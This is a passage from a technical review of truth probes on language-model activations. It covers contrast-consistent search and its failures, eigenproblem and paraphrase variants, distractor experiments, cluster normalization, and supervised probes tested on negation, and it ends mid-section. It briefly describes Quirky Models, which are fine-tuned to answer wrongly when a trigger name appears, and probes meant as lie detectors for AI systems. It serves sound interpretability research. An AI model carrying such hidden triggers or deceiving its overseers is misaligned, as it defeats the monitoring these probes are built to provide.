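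Burns objected that different directions can produce the same answers. In an example from the discussion, all true statements have the activation (1, 1, …, 1) and all false ones have (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate is then a perfect classifier and orthogonal to the others, yet they agree on every statement. Roger's own data support the objection, because removing the single direction between the average activations of true and false statements reduced both CCS and supervised probes to about 50% accuracy. The experiment did not compare the probes' answers question by question, which would be needed to show that there are 20 different features. It did show that CCS misses the direction that carries all of the linearly readable information, so CCS is a poor guide for removing that information from a model.

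Roger's results on the loss are more damaging to the original rationale. On new questions, the probe's loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that scores every text 0.4. It often rated both members of a pair as true, or both as false, with great confidence. Its answers were still mostly right because it tended to score the correct member higher, and the answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Burns replied that accuracy matters more than loss and that one can always include the questions of interest in the training data. But the argument for CCS was that few features other than truth are consistent. If a probe is inconsistent on new questions and still accurate, consistency is unlikely to explain its accuracy.

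### Why the loss fits any binary feature

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved from the definition of the CCS loss alone that even a perfect loss would not identify truth.

Take any feature h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. It could be whether the question mentions a European city, or whether it has an even number of letters. Now define a probe that gives the "Yes" text the score h(q) and the "No" text the score 1 − h(q). The consistency term is

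[h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

One of the two scores is always 0, so the confidence term is min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0. The total loss is zero, the lowest possible value. The averaged prediction is ½[h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))] = h(q), so the probe outputs the value of the feature. A real probe can only approach this limit, because σ never reaches 0 or 1.

One might hope that the problem arises only for such idealized scores. A second theorem rules this out by showing that any probe, however imperfect, has counterparts with the same loss and completely different answers. It requires a small correction to the confidence term, which in its original form rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. Farquhar and colleagues replace it with

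min(p₊, p₋, 1 − p₊, 1 − p₋)²

Given a probe p and any other way g of answering the questions, we keep p's scores where p and g give the same answer. Where their answers differ, we replace each score with one minus itself, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8.

- The consistency term is the square of p₊ + p₋ − 1. After the replacement, the expression inside the square is (1 − p₊) + (1 − p₋) − 1 = −(p₊ + p₋ − 1), which has the same square. In the example it is 0.01 both times.
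- The corrected confidence term takes the smallest of four numbers. The replacement only changes their order, so the smallest stays the same. In the example it is 0.1 both times.
- The averaged prediction changes from p̃ to 1 − p̃, here from 0.85 to 0.15, which turns a "Yes" into a "No".

The altered probe has the same loss as p on every question, and it gives the same answers as g throughout unless some p̃ is exactly 0.5. With the uncorrected confidence term, the loss in the example would have dropped from 0.05 to 0.02 instead of staying the same.

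These theorems place no restriction on how a probe computes its scores. CCS uses a linear probe, which must compute every score from the same θ and b. It can detect whether a question has an even number of letters only if some direction in activation space combines that property with the answer word. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that such probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them.

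The protection that linearity offers depends on the amount of data. A set of 600 questions yields 1,200 activations, while each activation of a model such as Llama-3.1-8B contains 4,096 numbers. When there are more numbers than activations, there will usually be a θ that fits any balanced assignment of answers to the training questions, including a random one. Such a probe would fail on new questions, and the high test losses that Roger found show that CCS probes do overfit in this way. The main alternatives to truth that also fit new questions are features that the model actually combines with the answer word. The loss does not favor truth over these features, so which one the probe detects depends on the prompt, the model and the optimizer. In several of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, CCS probes detected a feature other than truth.

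### The confidence term as a pull toward high variance

If the loss leaves so much open, something else must explain why CCS often finds truth. Schouten and Bloem looked for an explanation by removing one term of the loss at a time. They used Llama-2-7B and the five datasets on which CCS had worked reliably, with 30 random starts for each.

The stated purpose of the confidence term is to prevent the solution in which every score is 0.5. That solution arises only if θ has zero length or points in a direction along which the training activations do not vary. Schouten and Bloem ruled out both cases by fixing the length of θ at 1 and deleting the directions without variation. If the confidence term had no other function, the consistency term should then work well by itself. The table shows mean accuracy in percent.

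| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency only, 0.5 solution blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 | 59 |
| Spanish vocabulary | 99 | 96 | 64 | 74 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 | 67 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 | 64 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 | 58 |

Removing the consistency term, which gave the method its name, lowers accuracy averaged over the five datasets only slightly, from 95.6% to 93.8%. Removing the confidence term instead lowers it to 65.4%, close to what random probes achieve in other experiments, and preventing the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input does not help.

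Schouten and Bloem argue that extreme scores require large values of θ · x̃. If θ has a fixed length, these values occur only along directions in which the activations vary a lot, so the confidence term pulls the probe toward the top principal components. They confirmed this on film reviews. Probes trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Probes trained with the consistency term alone barely aligned with the leading components. Because the two texts of a pair differ mainly in the answer, the direction that separates right from wrong is often among these components, especially at the answer word.

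The consistency term fails by itself because its loss is low whenever both projections are close to zero. Suppose the two activations of a pair both have projections of 0.1 along one direction. They are not opposed, but the scores are both about 0.525 and the consistency loss is only 0.0025. Along another direction, the projections are clearly opposed, at 3 and −2. The scores are 0.95 and 0.12, and the loss is 0.005, twice as high. Minimizing the consistency term would therefore select the first direction, which does not distinguish the two activations.

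Fry and colleagues had reached a related conclusion with a simpler loss, which rewards large differences between the two projections and penalizes large sums, with an adjustable weight for each. It matched the direction that CCS finds only when the sums had at least 90% of the weight. This need not contradict Schouten and Bloem, even though the consistency term also favors small sums, because a small weight on the differences can still be decisive. Without it, the best direction is one along which the activations barely vary. When Fry and colleagues instead chose the weights for accuracy, their loss averaged 75.6%, against 71.1% for CCS. That choice required labels, so the result shows only that CCS does not balance the two terms in the best way.

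### Relative contrast consistency as an eigenproblem

The pull toward high variance helps when truth is salient and misleads when something else is more so. Schouten and Bloem therefore propose to measure how strongly the members of a pair oppose each other relative to how much they vary. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the projections of the "Yes" and "No" activations of pair i onto a direction. The relative measure is

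R = Σ(aᵢ + bᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)

R is 0 if the projections are always exact opposites and 2 if they are always equal. In the example above, R is 0.04 / 0.02 = 2 for the uninformative direction and 1 / 13, or about 0.08, for the informative one, so the ranking is now right.

A second version subtracts the variation instead of dividing by it:

Σ(aᵢ + bᵢ)² − Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²) = 2Σaᵢbᵢ

The best direction is the one for which this sum of products is most negative. Finding it needs no gradual training. Write X₊ for the matrix whose rows are the normalized "Yes" activations and X₋ for the corresponding "No" matrix. For a direction v of length 1, the sum equals vᵀMv, where M = X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊. The minimum is an eigenvector of M, that is, a solution of

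Mv = λv

for the most negative eigenvalue λ. The ratio leads to a similar equation. Standard software solves either one exactly, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point.

The formula also shows how this method differs from taking the top principal component of the differences, which maximizes Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² = Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²) − 2Σaᵢbᵢ. Projections of 6 and 0 score higher on that criterion than projections of 3 and −2, with a squared difference of 36 compared with 25, even though 6 and 0 don't have opposite signs. The eigenproblem ranks 3 and −2 higher because their product is −6, while the product of 6 and 0 is 0. This difference between the methods matters most at the full stop after the answer, where the principal component had come close to chance on several datasets. There, both versions of the eigenproblem reached 99% for city statements. For number comparisons, the subtraction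 version reached 93% and the ratio version 94%.

The eigenproblems match CCS almost exactly on datasets where CCS gives the same result from every starting point. The next table shows four datasets where the result of CCS can depend on the starting point, again in percent and at the answer word. EntailmentBank, SNLI and RTE are about whether one statement follows from others, and COPA is about causes and effects.

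| Dataset | CCS, worst run | CCS, median | CCS, best run | Eigenproblem, subtraction | Eigenproblem, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 84 | 86 | 87 | 84 | 86 |
| SNLI | 49 | 86 | 90 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA | 51 | 55 | 68 | 53 | 52 |
| RTE | 46 | 50 | 61 | 50 | 50 |

The eigenproblems remove the randomness but do not raise typical accuracy, and on SNLI they are less accurate than the median CCS run. They are mainly useful for diagnosis, because they rank other directions besides the best one, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the pairs are opposed along it. If the pairs isolate a single feature, one eigenvalue should stand out, as it does for Amazon reviews. The eigenvalues are closer together for COPA, where the first direction corresponds to sentiment and the second to the correct choice, and closer still for SNLI. The datasets where CCS was unreliable had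 eigenvalues that were close together, which suggests that different runs found different features.

However, eigenvalues cannot be used to identify what a feature represents. If only sentiment had varied within the COPA pairs, a single eigenvalue would have stood out, but the probe would still have been wrong about causes and effects.

Schouten and Bloem also used the method to look for several features at once. They took statements about cities in four versions, affirmative or negated and with the right or wrong country. Three perpendicular directions accounted for the differences. One separated true statements from false ones, one separated statements by whether they would be true without "not", and one separated affirmative statements from negated ones. The method cannot distinguish the best direction for classifying statements from the best direction for changing whether the model treats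 them as true. These can differ when truth overlaps with another feature in activation space, but each version of the eigenproblem gives the same answer for both purposes.

### Adding paraphrases and other constraints

Another response to an underdetermined objective is to add requirements that the probe must meet. A team at EleutherAI, an open research group, worked on this in 2023 and later published the result as VINC-S, which stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. The new requirement is invariance to paraphrase, which means that a probe for truth should give the same score to two sentences with the same meaning.

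The method starts with several paraphrases of each statement and of its negation. It then looks for the direction w of length 1 that maximizes

wᵀ(αA_conf + βA_inv + γA_cons + σA_sup)w

The weights α, β, γ and σ are zero or positive, and each matrix rewards one property:

- A_conf rewards high variance between statements, after averaging over the paraphrases of each.
- A_inv rewards low variance among the paraphrases of one statement.
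- A_cons rewards negative covariance between statements and their negations.
- A_sup rewards distance between the average true and the average false example, where labels are available.

The solution is again an eigenvector, now the one with the largest eigenvalue. When α = γ and the other weights are zero, the solution is the top principal component of the differences. When only σ is nonzero, the method becomes the mean-difference probe.

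Paraphrase invariance excludes features of the wording, such as a particular word in the sentence, but not features of the meaning. A description of a gloomy outcome is still gloomy when paraphrased, so a probe for sentiment would satisfy the constraint as well as a probe for truth.

The tests used Quirky Models, a benchmark of 12 tasks. Its models are fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appears in the text and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appears. The team trained its probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder questions with Bob, where the model's output is unreliable. Averaged over all layers, the best settings had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.630 for the mean-difference probe and 0.611 for the top principal component.

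EleutherAI calls the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful because the gains were small. Paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful", while variance was important, which surprised the team because it had considered that criterion unprincipled. The consistency term lowered the average over all layers, which agrees with Schouten and Bloem's ablation. A weakness of the test is that the probes read activations at the answer word, while the fine-tuning had concentrated on the last word of the prompt, so the pairs were unusual inputs for these models.

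Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replaced variance with a different criterion. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of true/false labels and then fine-tunes the model on them instead of training a probe. A set scores well if the model can predict each label from all the others, and it loses points for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one arithmetic problem as true. Consistency again only excludes trivial solutions, here the one that gives every example the same label, and predictability determines the choice among the rest. With Llama 3 models, the method matched training on correct labels for both mathematical solutions and common misconceptions. It did no better than chance on a task built for it to fail, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, because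 nothing led the model to group poems that way. The search recovers whichever concept makes the labels easiest for the model to predict, and neither part of the score refers to truth.

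## Unsupervised probes that find a more prominent feature than truth

The CCS loss does not distinguish truth from any other two-valued feature that the model combines with the answer word, so only experiments can show which one a probe finds. Farquhar and colleagues added a second feature to standard datasets, assigned at random regardless of the right answer, and checked whether the probes predicted the right answer or the added feature. On film reviews, the probes often predicted the added feature.

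### Random words and a stated opinion

Farquhar and colleagues used three models. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, generates text from left to right. T5-11B has an encoder and a decoder, and T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of it further trained to follow instructions. The researchers compared CCS with the top principal component of the pair differences and with k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the CCS run with the lowest loss.

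In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review and ended by calling its sentiment "positive" or "negative". The modified prompts added a word after the answer, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. With the ordinary prompts, all three methods classified the reviews well in Chinchilla. With the extra words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. The top component and k-means separated Banana from Shed instead. The CCS results depended on the random seed, and a substantial number of runs distinguished the two words with 100% accuracy.

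The subtraction cancels "Banana" itself, which appears in both texts of a pair, but not its combination with the answer word. Farquhar and colleagues discussed this with readers under *Discussion* (2023), the post accompanying their paper. The probe gives a high score to "positive" followed by "Banana" and to "negative" followed by "Shed", so it answers "positive" for every Banana review and "negative" for every Shed review. They guessed that without normalization, CCS would nearly always have found the answer word itself. Normalization removes that feature, so CCS finds the next most prominent one, whether or not it is truth.

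The effect varied across datasets and models. On DBpedia, where the model chooses which of two topics fits a text, the correct choice was more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the extra word. The top component and k-means stayed accurate, while CCS found the correct choice with some seeds and the extra word with others. In T5-11B, all unsupervised methods were near chance on DBpedia. A supervised probe solved the task, so the activations contained the answer, but perhaps not prominently enough for the unsupervised methods to find it. The extra words affected probes on T5-FLAN-XXL less than probes on the other two models, though its CCS results also depended on the seed.

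A second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and added, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." A randomly chosen opinion, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", followed the review, and the text ended with "I think it is" and one of the two answers. In Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. This time the CCS results did not split by seed.

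In Chinchilla and T5-11B, one mention of Alice's opinion was enough to make the unsupervised methods mostly detect that opinion. One mention had too little effect in T5-FLAN-XXL, so Farquhar and colleagues repeated the opinion in different words, up to seven times. With five mentions, the methods mostly detected Alice's opinion in this model too, although CCS still varied by seed. The researchers suspect that instruction tuning made the model more robust.

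These probes may not detect an opinion at all. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe that only checks whether Alice's word matches the final word would get the same scores, because labeling by word match and labeling by Alice's opinion give the same labels. The experiment shows that the probes did not track the sentiment of the review, but it can't show that they tracked a representation of what Alice believes.

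### An implied opinion and a change of wording

The third experiment avoided such word matching. Its prompts contained three solved examples in which Alice names the topic of a text. In the modified version, Alice answers correctly unless the text is about a company. The prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company" and won't say it in the next example either, then gives a new text without her opinion. Half of the new texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other half to decide which scores meant "true", so that accuracy on companies could fall below 50%.

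In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer for companies. The probes still did well on the other topics, which rules out a general failure. The top component and k-means stayed accurate on companies in Chinchilla, and all methods stayed accurate on them in T5-FLAN-XXL.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce this result on three smaller models. In Mistral-7B, no CCS probe adopted Alice's answers, and the top component was right on 100% of the company texts. They think model size is the most likely reason, because Alice's bias was not a prominent feature of Mistral's activations. Yet the bias lowered the accuracy of Mistral's output on company texts from 96% to 39%. Here unsupervised probes did what Burns and colleagues had hoped and gave the right answer even though the model's output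 was mostly wrong.

The fourth experiment added no distracting feature and only varied the instructions for questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset that invites common misconceptions. The default prompt asked whether a given answer was true or false. A "literal" prompt added advice to take questions literally and not to fall for myths, and a "professor" prompt attributed the same advice to a Professor Smith. In Chinchilla, accuracy was lower with the default prompt than with the other two, especially for the top-component and k-means methods. The differences were less systematic in the other two models, and T5-11B's accuracy was mostly at chance.

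Laurito and colleagues found the TruthfulQA results too variable to interpret and many of its questions ambiguous, so they switched to CommonClaim, another dataset of true and false claims. In Mistral-7B, the top component was 66% accurate with the default prompt and 79% accurate with either of the other two. A supervised probe reached 81% with all three. Since the supervised accuracy did not change, the other two prompts probably made truth more prominent without adding much information about it. A user without labels has no principled way to choose the wording, because finding the most accurate prompt requires labels.

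### Cluster normalization

Laurito and colleagues also proposed a remedy for planted features, called cluster normalization. It changes only the step before the probe's training:

1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair.
2. Sort these averages into clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that determines the number of clusters from the data.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, do the same for "No", and rescale the results.
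4. Train CCS or compute the top component as usual.

Truth should move the two activations of a pair in opposite directions, so it largely cancels in their average. The features that both texts share, such as the word "Banana", remain and determine the clusters. In the earlier example with two questions about Paris and two about Tokyo, both Paris pairs have an average of (0, 4, 0, 0) and both Tokyo pairs have an average of (0, −4, 0, 0), so they form two clusters. Within the Paris cluster, the mean "Yes" activation is (10, 4, 0, 3) and the mean "No" activation is (−10, 4, 0, −3). Subtracting these means removes the misleading combination of region and answer word and leaves pair differences of (0, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, −4, 0), which contain only truth.

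Laurito and colleagues clustered only the training data. They normalized the test data in the ordinary way because they wanted the probe to also work on texts unlike those in the training clusters. The table shows accuracy in percent for Mistral-7B, averaged over 50 runs.

| Test | Top component, ordinary | Top component, clustered | CCS, ordinary | CCS, clustered | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
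| Film reviews with random words | 51 | 81 | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Film reviews with Alice's stated opinion | 68 | 69 | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| CommonClaim, default prompt | 66 | 66 | 66 | 65 | 81 |
| CommonClaim, literal prompt | 79 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 81 |
| CommonClaim, professor prompt | 79 | 79 | 76 | 76 | 81 |

Cluster normalization recovered most of the accuracy lost to random words. In the test with Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but hardly changed the results for the top component. Results on five other models were broadly similar, and clustering helped less with opinions than with random words. On Phi-2, however, clustering made the probes worse on the opinion test. Clustering did not change the probes' sensitivity to prompt wording. Every question in a CommonClaim run has the same instructions, so no distractor divides the questions into clusters.

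The method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues think this holds in practice but needs more study. It might fail for film reviews, because the review is the same in both texts and its sentiment determines which answer is right. If the algorithm grouped positive reviews in one cluster and negative reviews in another, "positive" would be the right answer throughout the first cluster, and normalization would remove information about truth along with information about the answer word.

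Cluster normalization also can't distinguish what the model itself takes to be true from what it represents a character as believing. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same problem, because a simulated person's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. Burns had hoped that only a few features would behave like knowledge, so that researchers could check each one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because a model could represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, which help it predict internet text.

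*Discussion* has no clean demonstration of CCS finding the beliefs of simulated people. It describes an attempt that used claims implying a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. The researchers hoped CCS would find the beliefs of people with that stance, but many of the probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. Most of the researchers still put 90–95% on their hypothesis, and one put 75%. A commenter objected to the distinction between simulated beliefs and the model's own, arguing that a model like Chinchilla has learned only to imitate human text, so all its beliefs are simulated and it has none of its own for a probe to find.

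### Competing features in math problems and political claims

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on less artificial data. Besides unsupervised probes, they tried prompting methods, including bootstrapping, which repeatedly labels the examples and puts its own labels into the next round of prompts. They also trained a probe on an easy task with known answers, hoping it would also work on harder tasks.

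Their first dataset came from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Each prompt contained one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model had to judge the claim that the first was more correct than the second. They then added one of three features to a randomly chosen solution. For sycophancy, the prompt stated that a professor had given the same numerical answer as that solution. For punctuation, they changed the solution's punctuation marks, for instance by replacing periods with exclamation points. For tense, they rewrote the solution in the past or future tense.

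Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B when the professor favored one of the solutions. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the punctuation changed, and within 2 when the tense changed. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the professor is the most prominent of the three features. They infer this from the size of the drops and did not measure prominence separately. The inference fits the earlier experiments, where a feature lowered accuracy only when it was more prominent than truth.

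Cluster normalization gave no appreciable improvement here, according to *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. This may be because the professor's answer is a different number in each problem. It therefore has no recurring words like those in Alice's opinion, which always took one of two forms and so could divide the reviews into two clusters.

The next dataset, LIAR, needed no added feature. It contains political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each with a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's predictions matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels, as they should. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method still predicted leaning better than correctness.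 The only exceptions were probes that combined many principal components.

Correctness is also harder to judge than political leaning, because wording often reveals a statement's leaning, while judging correctness takes knowledge that an 8-billion-parameter model may lack. Missing knowledge would explain low accuracy on facts, but a user who asked about facts would still have received a classifier for politics. The result was similar for comments from news sites. Even when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the predictions of every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexually explicit content, or better.

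### Training sets with only right or only wrong answers

In principle, CCS should also fail when all training claims have the same truth value, because normalization then removes truth along with the answer word. Canavan and colleagues tested this by training probes on single GSM8K solutions and varying the share of correct ones from 0% to 100%.

CCS and the top component did much worse when the training set contained only correct solutions than when it was balanced, as expected. With only incorrect solutions, they did about as well as with a balanced set, or better. Canavan and colleagues call the second result surprising and do not explain it.

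The algebra may oversimplify by treating every false claim as equally false. Activations for a solution with an absurd result may lie farther from those for correct solutions than activations for a solution with a small slip. A small model may even represent some incorrect solutions as correct. Suppose that four incorrect solutions have truth components of −1, −1, −0.2 and 0.2. Their mean is −0.5, so normalization leaves −0.5, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, and the solutions still vary along the truth direction. If correct solutions vary less along this direction, that would also explain why training on them alone fails. Canavan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

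The favorable result may also be specific to math. When Canavan and colleagues trained on sequences of computer commands that were all or almost all harmless, most methods were poor at separating malicious sequences from safe ones.

### Confident scores for claims without an answer

Some claims have no correct answer, and a good truth probe should give them intermediate scores. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with normative political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. Using Llama 3.1 70B, they compared how much the scores varied on each kind of claim. Let G be the scores for math solutions, P the scores for political claims, and μ the mean of each set:

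relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

The denominator is the total variance of an equal mixture of the two sets. The next table gives three invented cases, all with a variance of 4 for the math scores.

| Case | Variance of political scores | Gap between the means | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political claims score near the middle | 0.25 | 0 | 94% |
| Equal confidence on both kinds of claim | 4 | 0 | 50% |
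| The probe separates math from politics | 0.25 | 4 | 33% |

None of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached 60%, although some ranked the math solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. CCS failed because it separated math from politics, as in the third case. Bootstrapping failed because it treated political claims as ordinary facts and classified all the liberal answers as correct. A supervised probe did much better, but its training data included political claims with a target score of 0.5.

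Part of the problem for CCS is the confidence term in its loss, which penalizes pairs of scores near 0.5, even though unanswerable claims should get such scores. The mixture of claims also made this failure easy. Canavan and colleagues concede that the large difference between math and politics is unrealistic and led some methods to sort the claims by subject. A more natural test would mix answerable and unanswerable questions on the same subject.

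### Ensembles and easy labels

A less prominent feature may still represent truth even if the most prominent one does not. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined the scores of many probes, which were either random directions or the leading principal components, and tried two ways of weighting the scores.

Consensus weighting uses no labels. It adds the probes one at a time and reverses any probe that disagrees with the current ensemble on at least half of the training examples. This keeps the probes from canceling each other out, but the consensus can form around any feature that many of them detect.

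The other approach gives more weight to probes that do well on an easy task with known answers. Each probe's weight is proportional to exp[(AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1], where the AUROC is measured on the easy task. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of a probe at chance. Canavan and colleagues also trained a single probe on the sum of the CCS loss for the hard examples and a supervised loss for the easy ones.

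Ensembles of principal components gave the clearest improvement. On LIAR, they were the only methods that avoided predicting political leaning when the prompt asked about facts. They still predicted toxicity on the news comments and remained overconfident on normative claims. Adding the supervised loss to CCS did not stop it from predicting political leaning on LIAR. Canavan and colleagues conclude that both ideas sometimes help but no technique reliably handles all three challenges.

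The choice of easy task may limit how much the labels help. The labels came from statements that one number is larger than another, which Garg's classifier could judge almost perfectly from wording alone. They can rule out political leaning, which is unrelated to the size of numbers, but not a feature like "the first number is bigger", which predicts the labels almost as well as truth does. In preliminary tests on math problems, adding several more datasets of simple statements to the training data left performance about the same.

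### Whether a user could notice the failure

Farquhar and colleagues admit that adding "Banana" and "Shed" is heavy-handed, and nobody would do it in practice. Truth was also prominent in much of the unmodified data. The ordinary film-review prompts gave accurate probes, and CCS beat prompting on average in Burns and colleagues' original tests. Laurito and colleagues generally found that distracting features had less effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, especially opinions. These results count against the idea that unsupervised probes usually find something irrelevant.

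However, these successes come from benchmarks, and Canavan and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks often contain no feature more prominent than truth, while real data may. In LIAR and the news comments, the competing features were part of the original data. A naturally occurring pattern could also be much harder to spot than an added word. In *Discussion*, Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose questions all happen to begin with either "What" or "Why".

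Without labels, a user can't rely on agreement between runs or methods to show that a probe has found truth. With random words, CCS gave different answers from different seeds, which would have been a warning. But when Alice stated an opinion, CCS runs with different seeds agreed on her opinion instead of truth in Chinchilla, and the other two methods found it too. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and the top component gave the same answers more often than their accuracies would predict, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

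A sample of correct labels would reveal the failure, but unsupervised methods are most useful where nobody can supply such labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that a probe meant to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice could be wrong for a long time before anyone found out. They recommend testing new methods on datasets with known difficulties of this kind, but acknowledge that real tasks may have other difficulties.

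## True/false labels on single statements: negation, likelihood and wording

When people can label statements as true or false, a probe no longer has to find truth by its prominence or consistency. The labels can still be aliased, because another feature, such as whether a statement's words commonly occur together, can match truth on every training statement. Researchers encountered this problem when they tested early probes on sentences containing "not".

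### The first supervised probes and the negation test

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a probe on labeled statements because they expected a statement's truth to help a model predict the text that follows. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" may well precede a remark that this is an old misconception, while the true version may precede a discussion of other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later showed that such patterns can produce a truth direction. They trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The model quickly memorized individual facts, then slowly learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions.

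Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 statements on six topics, mostly from tables. For example, they turned a true statement about hydrogen's atomic number into a false one by replacing 1 with 34, taken from another row. They trained a small neural network as a probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. In the best layer, the probe averaged 71% accuracy for the model OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B. Asking OPT directly, with a few solved examples, gave about 54%. The OPT probe fit 86.4% of its training data with the real labels but only 62.5% with shuffled labels, so memorization does not explain its success.

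The probe also did better than sentence probability. OPT assigns "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", largely because it is shorter. The probe scored the first statement 0.03 and the second 0.90. However, only two of the examples listed for this comparison were negated, and both were false, so a probe that labeled every negated statement false would also have classified them correctly.

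In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran the missing test on negated statements. They rebuilt the probe for LLaMA-30B, which has 60 layers, and negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies. About half of the negated statements were true. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
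|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Other topics, affirmative | 81 | 82 | 83 |
| Negated facts | Other topics, affirmative | 37 | 37 | 41 |
| Negated facts | All topics, plus negated companies | 60 | 57 | 53 |
| Companies | Other topics, affirmative | 74 | 77 | 72 |
| Negated companies | Other topics, affirmative | 43 | 46 | 56 |
| Negated companies | All topics, plus negated facts | 60 | 63 | 57 |

Five of the six probes trained only on affirmative statements did worse than chance on negated ones. Even the probes in the third row, which were trained on the affirmative version of every test statement and on 550 negated statements about companies, reached at most 60% accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that only coincides with truth in the training data.

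CCS did no better with pairs made of a statement and its negation. In the last layer, a CCS probe gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had learned to detect negation despite normalization. A linear probe could hardly have produced this split, because normalization gives both groups the same average activation. But this probe was a small neural network, and a nonlinear probe can use other differences between the groups.

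### Curated statements and likely text

The early datasets mixed many kinds of sentences, which made it hard to tell what had gone wrong. Marks and Tegmark therefore built sets of simple statements, each with a single template and topic, so that little except truth varies within a set. To make a false statement about a city, they drew the wrong country in proportion to its frequency in the true statements. Otherwise, a common country such as China would appear mostly in true statements, and a probe could use its name as a clue. They also joined pairs of city statements with "and". Each half was independently true with probability 1/√2 (about 71%), so the whole was true half of the time.

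Marks and Tegmark also used a dataset to test whether a probe detects likely text instead of truth. They had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, then ended each with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. The passages are not factual claims, so a probe trained to distinguish the two endings learns only about likelihood. This probe was accurate on Spanish vocabulary, where truth and log probability have a correlation of 0.95. It did worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where likelihood and truth are negatively correlated, such as negated vocabulary statements (−0.89). Probes trained on truth labels did better overall, so the activations must contain information about truth beyond how plausible the text is. This result concerns plain statements, and probes for chat transcripts need their own tests of likelihood.

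Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on statements together with their opposites. Adding negated city statements to affirmative ones improved average accuracy on other datasets, mainly because the probes became better at negated Spanish vocabulary, so they may only have learned to handle the word "not". But adding "x is smaller than y" to "x is larger than y" also helped, even though most of the test statements resembled neither. In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, every probe trained on both comparisons exceeded 95% accuracy on affirmative Spanish vocabulary.

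They suggest that the opposites counteract features such as "close association". Paris and France are closely associated, which makes an affirmative statement about them true and a negated one false. A probe can use the association to predict the labels if it is trained only on affirmative statements, but not if it is trained on both kinds.

The activations in LLaMA-2-13B fit this account. In early layers, the direction from false to true statements for statements containing "not" is opposite to the direction for statements without it. In later layers the two directions are at right angles, and in still later layers they line up. A similar change occurs with model size. The directions from false to true for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements are opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but the same in the 70-billion-parameter model.

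### Whether the model uses the direction

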